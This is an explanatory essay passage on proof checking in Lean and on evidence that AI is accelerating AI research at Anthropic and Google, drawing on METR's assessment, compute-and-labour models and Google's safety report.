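In mathematics, exact checking can provide such a test. A language model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small symbolic program then checks every step against fixed rules. The checker has no learned parts, and a persuasive style doesn't affect it. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI had released the month before came with proof code of this kind. People wrote the checker's rules by hand, and a learned model found the proofs.

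This division of labour fits the narrower form of the design-error explanation, which holds that hand-written logic works well for checking results but badly for proposing them. It fits less well with the view that everything symbolic was a mistake. Exact checking doesn't solve AM's original task, though, because Lean has no measure of whether a theorem was worth proving.

### AI that speeds up AI research

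AI companies now run a similar cycle with people in it. Researchers and AI agents propose changes to how a model is trained, experiments test the changes, and the company keeps the ones that work. If the old programs lacked a better way to propose changes, then AI that proposes and codes experiments should speed up progress even without more computation.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for such an effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement was a combined benchmark score, which rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate,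 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clear when Anthropic's internal models are included.

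Training a finished model is only one use of computation, however. Researchers also need it for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software depends on research labour $L$, human or AI, and on computation for experiments $R$:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto L^{0.55} R^{0.45}$$

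Under this formula, a company can double its rate of progress with 3.5 times the labour, 4.7 times the computation, or twice as much of both. Tadepalli argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy proportionally more computation for them. Labour would then account for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, he puts AI's share below half.

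His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and he gives no figures for what it did. Even if he is right, the company bought the extra computation because AI had made it worth buying. It is hard to say whether to credit that part to computation or to AI, as it was with AM's memory limits.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubling to how much faster the researchers must be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training computation. If each used to contribute half of the growth and computation keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's part in the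 speed-up.

She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so with computation unchanged, labour must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, she raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, and her estimate would fall if the company had added computation for experiments. But if it is roughly right, AI has made researchers several times faster while the whole cycle has only doubled in speed, because experiments still take computation and time, as EURISKO's simulated battles did.

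In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment. That supports the compute-scarcity explanation, or at least the view that writing code was not what had limited progress. A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing gains that the October index had not yet picked up, but the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it is based on measurement.

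The two companies may also differ in how they use AI or measure progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which shows that the measurements leave considerable room for disagreement.

People remain in the cycle at both companies. At Google, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Researchers there did describe "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.
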